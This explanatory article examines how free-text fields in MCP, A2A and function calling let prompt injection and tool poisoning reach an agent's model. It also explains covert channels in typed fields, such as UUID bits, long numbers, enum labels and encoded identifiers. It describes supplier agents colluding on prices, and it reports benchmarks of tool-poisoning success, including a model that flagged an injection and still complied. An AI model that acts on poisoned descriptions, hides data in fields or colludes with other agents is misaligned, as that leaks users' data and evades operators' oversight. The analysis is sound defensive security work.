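# Free text and untyped fields in AI agent protocols: MCP, Agent2Agent and function calling

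## How AI agents exchange messages with tools and with each other

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries out the decision. The model only reads and produces text, and in some cases images or audio. To look up a price, change a file or pass a job to another agent, it has to write a message that another program can act on, then read the response.

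Three conventions cover much of the communication between AI agents and tools, and among agents. Function calling is the interface between a model and its host, the application that runs the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a host to a server, a program that offers tools such as a weather lookup or a database query. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects two agents, often from different makers. All three use structured messages with named fields, but many of those fields accept any text, and a language model usually reads that text when it arrives. The types of the individual fields determine how much the structure limits what agents can tell each other.

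### The formats underneath

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a way of writing data as text. A JSON object is a set of members, each with a name and a value. A value is a string, a number, true, false, null, an array or another object. For example, `{"location": "New York"}` is an object with one member. Its value is a short string, but a JSON string can also hold text as long as a novel.

JSON Schema is a language for specifying which JSON is valid. A schema for the object above might require a member named `location` whose value is a string. A validator can then reject a message in which `location` is missing or is a number, but it will accept any string there. A stricter schema could list the permitted cities.

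JSON-RPC is a convention for asking another program to do something (RPC stands for "remote procedure call"). The caller sends an object with a `method`, which names the operation, and `params`, which hold the inputs. The reply repeats the request's identifier and carries either a `result` or an `error`, which has a numeric code and a message in words. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines `params` as a map from names to values of unknown type and allows a `result` to be any JSON object that includes a `resultType`. Only the definition of a particular method can set tighter limits.

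Protocol Buffers is Google's system for defining messages. A developer writes a file that gives each field a name, a number and a type, and a compiler turns the file into code that reads and writes those messages in a compact binary form or as JSON. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* identifies a file of this kind as the authoritative definition of A2A. The MCP maintainers write their definition in the programming language TypeScript and generate a JSON Schema from it. Protocol Buffers types are stricter than JSON for numbers and fixed lists of options, but a `string` field still accepts any text.

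### One weather request through function calling and MCP

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in New York. The host might be Claude, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor, which are all on Model Context Protocol's list of supporting products. The host contains one client for each server in use. A client is the host's connector to exactly one server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026).

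The client first asks the server which tools it offers, a step that does not depend on the user's question. In the worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a tool's name (`get_weather`), a description in English, and a schema with one required string for the location. The host places this information in the model context, the text and other input that the model reads before producing its next output.

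The next step is function calling, in which the model emits a short structured output that names `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location. The model doesn't run the tool itself. The host parses the output and decides whether to go ahead, and under MCP guidance a human should always be able to refuse. Some model vendors guarantee a well-formed call through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema.

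The client then turns the model's choice into a JSON-RPC request:

`{"method": "tools/call", "params": {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "New York"}}}`

The full request also includes an identifier, the protocol version and the client's capabilities. These are all needed because MCP is now stateless, so a server must not rely on information from earlier requests. Over HTTP, the headers also contain the method and tool name, which lets a gateway route the call without reading the body, according to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026).

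The server looks up the weather and returns a `result`. Its `resultType` is `complete`, its error flag is false, and its `content` list contains one text block reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host copies the text into the model's context, and the model writes a reply to the user. If the server first needs a user name or a confirmation, it can return `input_required` instead of `complete`, and the client repeats the call with the answer included.

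This design prevents servers from reading the full conversation, because the host keeps the history and sends each server only the information it needs. But the server's text still enters the same context as the user's instructions. The host can label that text as a tool result, but the model processes both the label and the text as a sequence of tokens.

### The same question sent to another agent

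Now suppose the assistant has no weather tool but knows of an agent that handles such questions. Its client first fetches that agent's Agent Card, usually from a fixed path on the agent's domain. The card is a JSON document describing the agent and its skills. The client then sends a `SendMessage` request. In the example from A2A Protocol, the message has an identifier, a role that marks it as coming from the client, and one part with the text "What is the weather today?" A part is a unit of content, which can also be a file or JSON data.

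Unlike the MCP request, the A2A message does not name an operation or fill in a declared parameter. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the Protocol Buffers definitions, lists the fields of a message: identifiers, the role, the parts, metadata, extensions and references to other tasks. None of these fields selects one of the receiver's skills, so in the weather example the receiving agent has to work out what the sender wants from the English sentence.

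The reply is either a task or a message. A task is a record of a piece of work, with its own identifier and state. In the weather example, the agent returns a completed task with an artifact (an output of the task) titled "Weather Report", whose text forecasts sun and a high of 75°F. A direct message suits quick answers. The tutorial *A2A protocol* describes a booking agent that checks a flight's status and starts a timer. The agent answers with a message if the airline data arrives before the timer runs out. Otherwise, it opens a task in the working state and fills in the result later.

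A task's state comes from a fixed list of values. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, counts nine, including working, failed and input required. Programs use this field to track the task's progress, while the model reads the task's findings in a text field that isn't restricted to a fixed list.

Sources disagree about when `SendMessage` returns. The specification's prose requires it to return immediately. Ghumare warns that by default the call blocks until the task ends or needs something from the client, unless the client sets a flag to return at once. Google Cloud's reference includes that flag, which supports Ghumare's account.

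A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client has no access to its tools, memory or plans. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose manager agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's own inventory system and A2A to ask suppliers' agents for an ingredient. A supplier's agent may take several turns to handle the request and may call its own tools. The choice of protocol depends on the kind of interaction, since the same system can offer both interfaces and a simple A2A skill could equally well be an MCP tool. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* advises using MCP for tools and A2A for agents.

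### Dates, control and use

| Interface | First release | Current version | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | June 2023, by OpenAI | Differs by vendor | Each model vendor |
| MCP | November 2024, by Anthropic | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation, since December 2025 |
| A2A | April 2025, by Google | 1.0, from March 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation, since August 2026 |

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250 in August 2026, and that its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A2A had already spent about a year under the Linux Foundation itself, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A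 in August 2025.

MCP use has grown very quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports 5 billion downloads of the official software kits, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Monthly downloads rose from just over 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so these figures are a poor measure of the number of people or servers. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, has more direct evidence of use. Its director of AI strategy reported in July 2026, when the current MCP revision came out, that agents make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries.

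The available figures for A2A mostly count supporters. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organizations rose from about 50 to more than 150 in the first year, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon cloud products support the protocol. Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organizations. Neither number measures traffic, but A2A does have large deployments. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is adopting A2A so that users can start messages and calls through assistants like Celia.

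### Why someone would want narrow messages

Prompt injection is text in data that a model reads as an instruction and acts on. Anyone who can add text to a web page, support ticket or file that an agent will later read can attempt it, and agents that exchange free text can pass the instruction on. In the restaurant example, someone could plant an instruction on a page that a supplier's agent consults. The supplier's model could then repeat the instruction, perhaps reworded, in its reply to the restaurant's model, which can access the inventory system and place orders. If the reply could hold only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, it could not carry the instruction. The supplier's agent could still quote a false price, because restricting the fields does not verify their values.

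Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) both call for checks that are hard to perform on free text. The draft tools page on the official MCP site advises clients to validate tool results before passing them to the model. When the result is a string, any text passes a type check, so someone has to judge the content itself. The A2A specification requires implementations to sanitize user-provided content against injection attacks but doesn't specify a method.

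Auditing is a second reason to use typed fields. MCP clients should log tool use, and A2A agents should provide audit trails for sensitive operations while keeping credentials and personal data out of the logs unless they are needed. If an order's amount has its own numeric field, a short program can find every order above $500. Finding the same orders in agent conversations takes a person or another model, and that model is also vulnerable to injection. Personal data is just as hard to find in prose, because it can appear in any sentence.

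Two suppliers' agents that can exchange free text could also agree on a minimum price without anyone at either company telling them to. Limiting their messages to fields for product, quantity and price leaves far less room for such a deal, but still some, because the last digits of a price can serve as a signal. One can calculate a field's capacity, which is the number of bits it can carry. A limit on that capacity holds only if the receiving model reads nothing outside the typed fields, the types are narrow, some component rejects messages that do not fit them, and the sender cannot change what a value means.

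### Why the designers chose free text

The receiver is a language model, which is good at reading prose. An English description lets it use an unfamiliar tool without a programmer writing code to connect the two. According to Cisco's *MCP and A2A*, MCP appealed to organizations early on because they could turn their programming interfaces into natural language that a model can interpret. Prose also helps when a call fails, because it can give the model much more information than a bare error code. The documentation for Model Context Protocol's C# software kit gives the example of a date in the wrong format, where a written explanation lets the model correct the date and try again.

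Free text is also easy to produce. The first design principle in the MCP architecture is that servers should be extremely easy to build, and a string is perhaps the simplest output a server can return.

The case for free text is stronger still between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, before A2A engineers had to write custom integration code for each pair of agent frameworks. If 150 organizations each had one agent and every pair needed its own agreed format, they would need 11,175 formats (150 × 149 / 2). A shared vocabulary would avoid this work, but someone has to write one for every trade, and agents from different makers start without one. A2A supplies common terms for the exchange itself (task, message, artifact) and leaves the subject matter to the parties. Jones and Blount defend this choice, arguing that putting every domain's rules into the core would make the protocol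 harder to implement and slower to evolve.

Fixed forms also fail on cases their designers did not foresee. In the restaurant example, the supplier's agent can suggest a substitute when an ingredient is out of stock. If it had to use an order form with no field for substitutes, it would have to refuse the order or send the wrong thing. In another example from the specification, a user asks for a flight without naming cities, and the agent asks where the user wants to fly from and to.

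These arguments justify offering a free-text field more than they justify using it for everything. As an example in its A2A documentation, the medical AI company Corti uses a request for the ICD-10 code for asthma. ICD-10 is a published list of diagnosis codes, so the answer could go in a field that accepts only those codes. Commerce protocols have gone further in using structured data. The Universal Commerce Protocol defines structured checkout data that agents exchange inside A2A messages, and the Agent Payments Protocol adds verifiable proof that someone authorized the purchase. In commerce, the parties had a shared vocabulary to write down, and misreading a message costs money.

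## What a typed field can and cannot constrain

A type is a rule about which values a field accepts. Suppose the supplier's agent in the restaurant example replies with a `stock` field whose type allows four values: `plenty`, `low`, `out` and `discontinued`. The type fixes the shape of the message, because `stock` must hold a string. It also limits how much information the field can carry, because the string must be one of those four. But the type doesn't settle what the value means or whether it is true. The value `low` could mean two crates or twenty, and the supplier could send it when the warehouse is full.

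A schema can fix a value's type without restricting its content, as `{"type": "string"}` does. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft specification, defines a schema as a grammar for the set of valid JSON documents. The larger that set, the more information a document can carry. Annotations, such as a field's `description`, convey meaning but never cause a document to be rejected. The draft also forbids validation rules that depend on anything except the schema and the document, so a validator cannot check whether a stock level matches what is in the warehouse.

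Older agent languages fixed one part of a message's meaning, the speech act, which is whether the message is a request, a query or an assertion. An A2A message has no field for this. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) presented the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which has a set of named speech acts. But KQML messages are "oblivious to the content they carry", according to *Content*, a page of KQML documentation. A later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) lists 13 message parameters, of which only the speech act is mandatory. The sender can choose the formal language of the content, which another parameter names. Labrou, Finin and Peng, comparing KQML with FIPA's language, complained that disputes over semantics had drawn attention away from practical questions.

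### Open and closed schemas

A free-text field is a declared field whose type accepts any string. It can hold a city name, a database query or a short story. An escape hatch is a place where a protocol accepts content that no schema describes. For example, an MCP error can include a `data` member of any type.

JSON Schema objects are open by default, which means they accept fields that the schema does not name. The author can close an object by setting `additionalProperties` to false, but has to do this separately for each nested object. The schema `{"type": "object"}` accepts any object, while `{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false}` accepts only an empty one. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends the closed form for tools that take no parameters. If the schema for the supplier's reply is open, the supplier can add a `note` field containing a page of text, and the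 reply will still be valid.

Other keywords restrict the values of the named fields. Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2020), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define them for the version of JSON Schema that MCP uses by default:

- `enum` lists the permitted values.
- `pattern` requires a string to match a regular expression, a formula for text such as "five digits".
- `maxLength` limits the number of characters in a string.
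- `minimum` and `maximum` set the ends of a numeric range.
- `multipleOf` sets the step between permitted numbers.

These keywords are easy to get wrong. A pattern can match anywhere in a string, so `[0-9]{5}` accepts any text that contains five digits in a row. The schema author has to write `^[0-9]{5}$` to make the pattern cover the whole string. Numeric limits apply only to numbers, so a field with a minimum and a maximum but no `type` accepts any string. A misspelled keyword limits nothing, because validators should treat keywords they don't recognize as annotations.

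### Counting the bits

A field that accepts N distinct values has a capacity of log₂ N bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A field that accepts only the four stock levels has a capacity of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A version-4 UUID, a common kind of random identifier, has 32 hexadecimal digits, or 128 bits. The format reserves 6 of those bits to mark the kind of UUID, which leaves 122. Printable ASCII consists of the 95 characters on an English keyboard, including the space. Each carries log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits, so 200 of them carry about 1,314 bits.

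| Field | Accepted values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 |
| Enum with four labels | 4 | 2 |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Exactly five digits | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Version-4 UUID | 2¹²² | 122 |
| 200 printable ASCII characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 |
| 200 Unicode characters | 1,112,064²⁰⁰ | 4,017 |
| String with no `maxLength` | No limit | No limit |

`maxLength` counts Unicode characters from any script, so a 200-character limit without a pattern allows about three times as much information as 200 ASCII characters.

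The calculation does not require an estimate of how likely each value is. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same rule to any channel whose output depends only on its input. The capacity of such a channel is the logarithm of the number of reachable outputs, and one can count those outputs by listing them.

Ordinary English uses only a small part of this capacity, because each letter is fairly predictable from the letters before it. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage, and he estimated from their success rate that English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. At one bit per character, a 200-character English note carries about 200 bits, less than a sixth of the ceiling.

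That average applies to text written to be understood, but a sender who wants to smuggle data can choose any string the field accepts, and 200 characters of apparent gibberish can hold five 256-bit encryption keys. A guarantee about how much data the field can carry must therefore use the maximum. Even at the lower figure, the field has room for a prompt injection, since 200 characters is more than 30 words and an instruction can be much shorter.

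Capacity also adds up across fields and messages. Sending the two-bit `stock` field 657 times gives a supplier as much capacity as sending one 200-character string. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents that have to act on untrusted data, limits this total by giving each task a budget in bits. A monitor subtracts from the budget for every answer that reaches the planning model, and the amount depends on how many answers were possible rather than which one was given. A yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With a 10-bit budget, an attacker who controls the untrusted data can choose among at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action for the agent, if everything else stays the same.

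The monitor also counts the bits carried by list lengths, optional fields and ordering, unless the schema fixes them or the monitor hides them. An optional yes-or-no field has three states (true, false and absent), so it carries 1.58 bits. A list of ten known items carries almost 22 bits through its order alone, because the items can appear in 3,628,800 different orders.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by capacity, with a yes-or-no value below an enum and an enum below a string. In its system, a policy can allow an agent to take a consequential action based on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, because the text then has at most one bit of influence. The same policy can refuse a string. But *Trident* acknowledges that a single bit can still select a harmful action if the agent has permission to take it. If the question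 is whether to pay an invoice, a false "yes" costs the full amount.

### Four conditions for a limit that holds

Types limit what one agent can tell another only when four conditions all hold: coverage, narrowness, enforcement and fixed meaning. The example of the restaurant and its supplier shows what happens when any one is missing.

Coverage means that everything the receiving model reads passes through a field with a declared type. Suppose the restaurant's host checks the `stock` field properly but also copies the supplier's cover email into the model's context. The supplier can write anything in the email, so the two-bit limit on `stock` makes no difference.

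Types are narrow when each one accepts so few values that it can carry little information. If the reply declares a string field called `delivery_note`, the supplier can send a page of instructions in it, even if the host validates every field and shows the model nothing else.

Enforcing a schema means rejecting messages that do not fit it. Without a validator, the supplier's agent can put a paragraph in `stock`, and the restaurant's model will read it. The check has to run somewhere the receiver trusts. Constrained decoding on the supplier's side would produce valid replies, but the restaurant can't tell whether a dishonest supplier has switched it off.

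A value has a fixed meaning if that meaning is settled in advance and the sender's own text cannot alter it. Suppose the reply has a field for the warehouse aisle, which accepts one letter from A to Z and so carries 4.7 bits. Every reply passes the validator, and the model reads nothing else. Over 40 replies, the supplier picks letters that spell a sentence. The restaurant's model still has the earlier replies in its context, so it may read the sentence and act on it. A program that only looks up each aisle on a map would not act on the sentence, because its code fixes what the letters do.

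A receiver can limit how much information reaches the model even when the sender writes free text. The host can run a program that maps every incoming message to one of a few values, and show the model only that value. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* bases this approach on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that implies processing a message cannot add information about its source. If the program has eight possible outputs, the sender can convey at most 3 bits per message through it, however long the message is.

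### The weather tool in the MCP specification

The MCP documentation has included an example tool called `get_weather_data` since at least the June 2025 revision. Unlike the `get_weather` tool described earlier, it returns structured content, a JSON value that a client can check against the tool's output schema. The schema requires a numeric `temperature`, a string `conditions` and a numeric `humidity`. The sample response contains 22.5, "Partly cloudy" and 65.

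This output is easy for a program to use, but the schema hardly limits what the server can send to the model. The `conditions` field has no `enum`, `pattern` or `maxLength`, so ten pages of text would be as valid as "Partly cloudy". Restricting the field to a list of a dozen sky conditions would have reduced its capacity to about 3.6 bits. The two numbers have no limits either. `humidity` is described as a percentage, but −4,000 would pass because a description is only an annotation.

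The example also fails the other three conditions. Its schema is open, so a server can add a member called `advisory` and put anything in it. The server should also repeat the whole result in a text block, which the output schema does not cover. Model Context Protocol requires servers to return results that fit the schema but only recommends that clients check them. A hostile server will ignore that requirement, so any protection depends on the client choosing to check. The server also writes the descriptions that give each field its meaning.

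### Hard cases

An enum is harder to classify when its labels are whole sentences. Suppose one of four labels is an instruction to pay a deposit today. The field still carries only 2 bits, because the sender can only choose a label. The danger depends on who wrote the labels. If the restaurant's own developer wrote them, the model can read only sentences that the developer chose. In MCP, the server supplies the output schema, so a hostile server can put an instruction in a label. A host that shows the schema to its model will then deliver the instruction before the first call. Coverage must therefore include the schema itself. In *Trident*, the planning model can write schemas for questions about untrusted text but never reads that text. The monitor rejects any schema that would return the text verbatim.

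JSON Schema represents a date as a string with the annotation `"format": "date"`. Wright and colleagues require validators to leave format checks off by default, so an ordinary validator will accept a paragraph in a date field. With the check on, the field accepts the 3,652,425 dates from the year 0000 through 9999, which can carry 21.8 bits. A delivery date within the next 30 days needs only 4.9 bits, but a fixed schema cannot refer to today's date, so the host has to generate a new schema each day or check the range in its own code. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a system in which an isolated model reads untrusted content and answers the main agent with typed values. The main agent must set a minimum and a maximum for any number it asks for, but need not set them for dates.

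Identifiers can contain hidden text. The MCP documentation suggests using a version-4 UUID to name stored data, such as a shopping basket, when a server does not authenticate its users. A pattern can check that the digits and hyphens are in the right places, but no validator can determine whether the 122 bits that are supposed to be random really are. A server could use them to encode 18 printable ASCII characters of its choice. Identifiers with no set format can hold far more. In one example from the same documentation, the client returns a string when it retries a call. The string begins `eyJsb2NhdGlvbiI6Ik5ldyBZb3JrIn0`, which looks random but is `{"location":"New York"}` in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters. A host can avoid this by storing the identifier and giving the model a short number instead, which carries 3 bits if eight baskets are open.

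A number field can carry a long message because JSON does not limit the number of digits. At two digits per character, a humidity reading with 400 decimal places can encode a 200-character message. Many programs store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format, which limits the capacity to 64 bits. Setting a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100 still leaves about 62 bits, because almost half of the format's positive values lie below 1. Also requiring a multiple of 0.1 leaves only 1,001 values, or just under 10 bits.

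How much a long number matters depends on the threat. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes that an agent that reads untrusted data should send only certain data types, and no free text, to the agent that takes actions. One permitted type is the integer, with no stated limit on its size, so a single value can carry any amount of information. The rule can still block most injections, because a model is unlikely to treat a long number as an instruction unless something else in its context tells it to decode the digits, but it would do little against two agents that had already agreed on a code.

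The way a sender writes a value can also carry information. Under JSON Schema, a validator must treat 22.5 and 22.50 as the same number and ignore extra spaces between members. A language model reads the characters themselves, so a server could use trailing zeros or line breaks as a signal. A message might also contain two members with the same name. JSON Schema does not define how to handle duplicates, so a validator might check one of them while the model reads both. The host can remove these channels by parsing each message, rejecting duplicate names, and writing the values out again in one standard form before the model reads them.

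## Descriptions of tools and agents

A hostile server can put an instruction for an agent's model in a tool definition, an attack known as tool poisoning. The model reads the server's tool definitions before it makes any call, so it reads the instruction even if it never calls the tool.

### What an MCP server can write

A tool definition in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) consists mostly of strings, and the protocol suggests a maximum length for only one of them, the tool's name.

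| Field | Type | Limit on the text |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | String | Should be 1 to 128 characters, using only ASCII letters, digits, `_`, `-` and `.` |
| `title` | String | None |
| `description` | String | None |
| Parameter names, descriptions, enum labels and defaults | Any valid JSON Schema | None |
| `annotations` | A title and four true-or-false hints | None on the title |
| Server `instructions` | String | None |

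Even the limit on names is only a recommendation. A name that follows it can have 128 characters from a set of 65, so it can hold about 771 bits (128 × log₂ 65). That is long enough for a sentence of about twenty words joined by underscores.

A tool's input schema must describe an object but can otherwise use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword. These include `default` and `examples`, which, like `description`, don't restrict which values are valid. The server also chooses the parameter names, which can be whole sentences, just like enum labels. The Model Context Protocol change log shows that the 2026-07-28 revision loosened the rules to allow all 2020-12 keywords in both input and output schemas. The change also lets careful authors write tighter schemas with conditional rules.

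Model Context Protocol requires a client to reject a tool because of text in its definition in only one case. Over HTTP, a server can request that the client copy a parameter into a header so that a gateway can read it. If the header name contains a line break or another forbidden character, the client must drop the tool. The protocol doesn't require the client to drop a tool because its description contains instructions to the model, even if they run to many pages.

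The `instructions` field covers the whole server. A client may add this text to the system prompt, where a host puts its own standing rules for the model. Model Context Protocol (2025) advises server developers to keep instructions short and relevant to the server's tools, and recommends that clients let users review them. But a hostile developer can ignore the advice, and a client doesn't have to show the text to anyone.

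Function calling has similar fields. OpenAI's interface takes a `name`, a `description` and a schema called `parameters`, while Anthropic's calls the schema `input_schema`. The host fills these in from the MCP definition. Neither interface has a separate field for an MCP server's instructions, so the model sees them only if the host puts them in a prompt.

Model vendors enforce limits on names. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried a tool name containing a line break and an HTML comment. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosted the models, rejected the name in seven of the agent frameworks they tested, and the framework AG2 rejected it with its own check. Shaikh and Montaruli found no comparable check on descriptions in any framework.

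### What an Agent Card declares

An A2A client learns what another agent does from its Agent Card. Google Cloud's field list requires a name and a description for the agent, plus a list of skills. Each skill must have an `id`, a `name`, a `description` and keywords (`tags`), and can also have sample prompts (`examples`). All of these are plain strings with no stated maximum length, and the lists can have any number of items. The descriptions of the card's login methods and extensions can also contain prose.

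A skill's `inputModes` and `outputModes` list media types, which are standard labels for file formats, such as `image/png`. The label `application/json` covers any JSON document. A skill has no field for an input or output schema, so a client that sends JSON has to get the expected structure some other way.

The sample card in the A2A Protocol specification describes a route planner with two skills. The route optimizer accepts JSON or plain text, but the card shows the JSON's structure only in one example prompt, an object with an origin, a destination and a list of preferences containing `avoid_ferries`. A client can imitate this example, but the card doesn't specify whether the preferences are optional or which other values are valid. The map generator accepts only JSON, yet both of its example prompts are English sentences, so a client has no example of the JSON to imitate.

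Because of this, matching a task to an agent's skill still takes either a model call or a routing table that the developer builds, as Ghumare notes. A model that does the matching has to read the card's prose. Some proposals would add types to skills, but skills are untyped in version 1.0.

### How descriptions give typed fields their meaning

In the `get_weather_data` example, the numeric `temperature` field has the description "Temperature in celsius". If the server changed "celsius" to "fahrenheit", a reading of 22.5 would mean a hard frost instead of a mild day. Every message would still pass validation, because the field would still be a number.

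MCP's own guidance suggests stating a handle's lifetime in the description of the tool that creates it. A handle is an identifier that a server returns, for example for a stored shopping basket, and that the model passes back in later calls. The description could state that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity, so that the model can see this when deciding whether to create one. The protocol could have a number field for the lifetime, as it already does for how long a client may cache the list of tools. But it has no concept of a handle, so the lifetime goes in the description as free text.

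The fixed-meaning condition fails when the sender of a value also writes the field's description. Suppose the supplier in the restaurant example writes the description of the two-bit `stock` field, and says in it that `low` means buyers should double their order to be sure of a delivery. When the supplier then sends `low`, the validator accepts it and a monitor counts 2 bits, but the restaurant's model may order twice as much as it needs. The model reads the description once and then uses it like a codebook to interpret every later value, so counting only the bits in the replies leaves out the text that gives them their effect. The restaurant can prevent this by writing its own definitions of the four values.

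A small experiment from Model Context Protocol shows that a server's text can change which tools a model uses. GitHub's MCP server offers a one-step tool for reviewing code and a three-step process that allows comments on individual lines. Two models each reviewed the same code changes ten times with a server instruction to use the three-step process and ten times without. GPT-5-Mini followed the process in eight sessions with the instruction and two without, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in nine with the instruction and all ten without. One sentence from the server was apparently enough to change GPT-5-Mini's usual behavior, though ten sessions per condition are too few to measure the effect precisely, and both models are now old.

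### How often tool poisoning works

The security company Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning in April 2025, showing that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Claude Desktop and Cursor leak data. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tested three kinds of attack on 20 agents using 45 real MCP servers. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, success rates reached 72.8%. They also cite an automated attack by Li and colleagues that reached 84.2% even though the model never calls the poisoned tool. These benchmarks count an attack as successful if the model produces the call the attacker wants, whether or not the call runs or causes harm.

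Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, therefore actually ran the tools. They connected each agent to a legitimate server with five working tools and to a malicious server with poisoned definitions. The agent could read a folder containing a planted secret, and the user gave it a harmless task. A separate web server stood in for the attacker and logged any request it received. An attack counted as successful if this web server received a request, or if the agent made a tool call that the attacker wanted, such as reading a planted file or sending data to the attacker's address.

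The tests covered 18 models in 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's interface used directly) against 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 combinations. They ran in July 2026, and the results were presented at a workshop in November. Of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) were successful attacks. A second full run gave nearly the same overall rate.

The secret reached the attacker's web server in 255 cases, or 2.8% of the total. That figure understates the danger, because in 1,067 other cases the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. In the test, those tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker running the server would have received whatever data the call contained.

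The choice of model made the largest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's models became much safer between generations, but Mistral Large 3 was about twice as vulnerable as its predecessor. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call anyway.

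The frameworks did little to stop the attacks. In nine of the 12 setups, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time on average, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checked descriptions. The rate for Pydantic AI was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which 14 of the scenarios used. The rate for AG2 was 4.6% because its tool-running component seldom completed the calls that the attacks needed. The researchers conclude that, apart from accidents like these, all the resistance came from the models. However, the framework can matter a lot for a particular model. For Llama 4 Maverick, the success rate differed by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar setups.

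The results are less informative about individual fields. Attacks through tool descriptions account for 26 of the 45 scenarios and succeeded 27.2% of the time. Scenarios that used a language other than English succeeded much more often, at 66.0%. An attack involving annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time, and one on how the model fills in parameters succeeded 51.9% of the time, the highest rate of any category. But each of these two categories has only one scenario, so a different wording could have given a very different result. The published breakdown has no separate rate for parameter descriptions. Several categories named after other channels, such as notifications, test false claims about those channels in a tool's description.

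### Description length and quality in public servers

Honest descriptions are usually short. Of the 125 that Shaikh and Montaruli collected from ten public MCP servers, only three were longer than 500 characters. A 500-character limit would therefore inconvenience few developers, but it would do little for security. Only two of the 45 attack scenarios contained a longer description, and 500 printable ASCII characters can still carry about 3,285 bits.

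Quality is a bigger problem than length. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined more than 10,000 MCP servers for "smells", signs of a badly written description. It grouped 18 kinds of smell under accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness, and found them throughout the MCP ecosystem. It also deliberately altered descriptions and measured how the tools' performance changed. A model that depends on descriptions to interpret typed fields will therefore often have poor ones, even when nobody is attacking it.

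### The case for removing or freezing descriptions

If descriptions are this risky, a host could remove them, or freeze them so that the model only ever sees a version that someone has approved. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Models act on text in tool descriptions.
2. The server that writes a description may be the party that the types are meant to limit.
3. Changing a description can change what a typed value means without failing validation.
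4. No filter can reliably separate harmful descriptions from useful ones.

The poisoning tests support the claim that models act on descriptions, although the best models now rarely fall for the attacks in the study. This may not mean that the problem will disappear as models improve. The scenarios came from published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have seen similar attacks in training. They also used the same text against every model, and an attacker who tailors a description to one model may do better.

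Whether a server is a possible adversary depends on who runs it. A company that connects its own agent to its own server has little reason to worry about the descriptions. Makers of agent software tend to assume that servers are trusted. Shaikh and Montaruli reported weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five reports. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet outside servers themselves. The assumption of trust is hard to defend for a server that a user has installed from a public registry. A host that can trust a server completely doesn't need narrow types to limit what the server sends, except when the server's results include someone else's text.

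The temperature example is enough to establish the premise about meaning.

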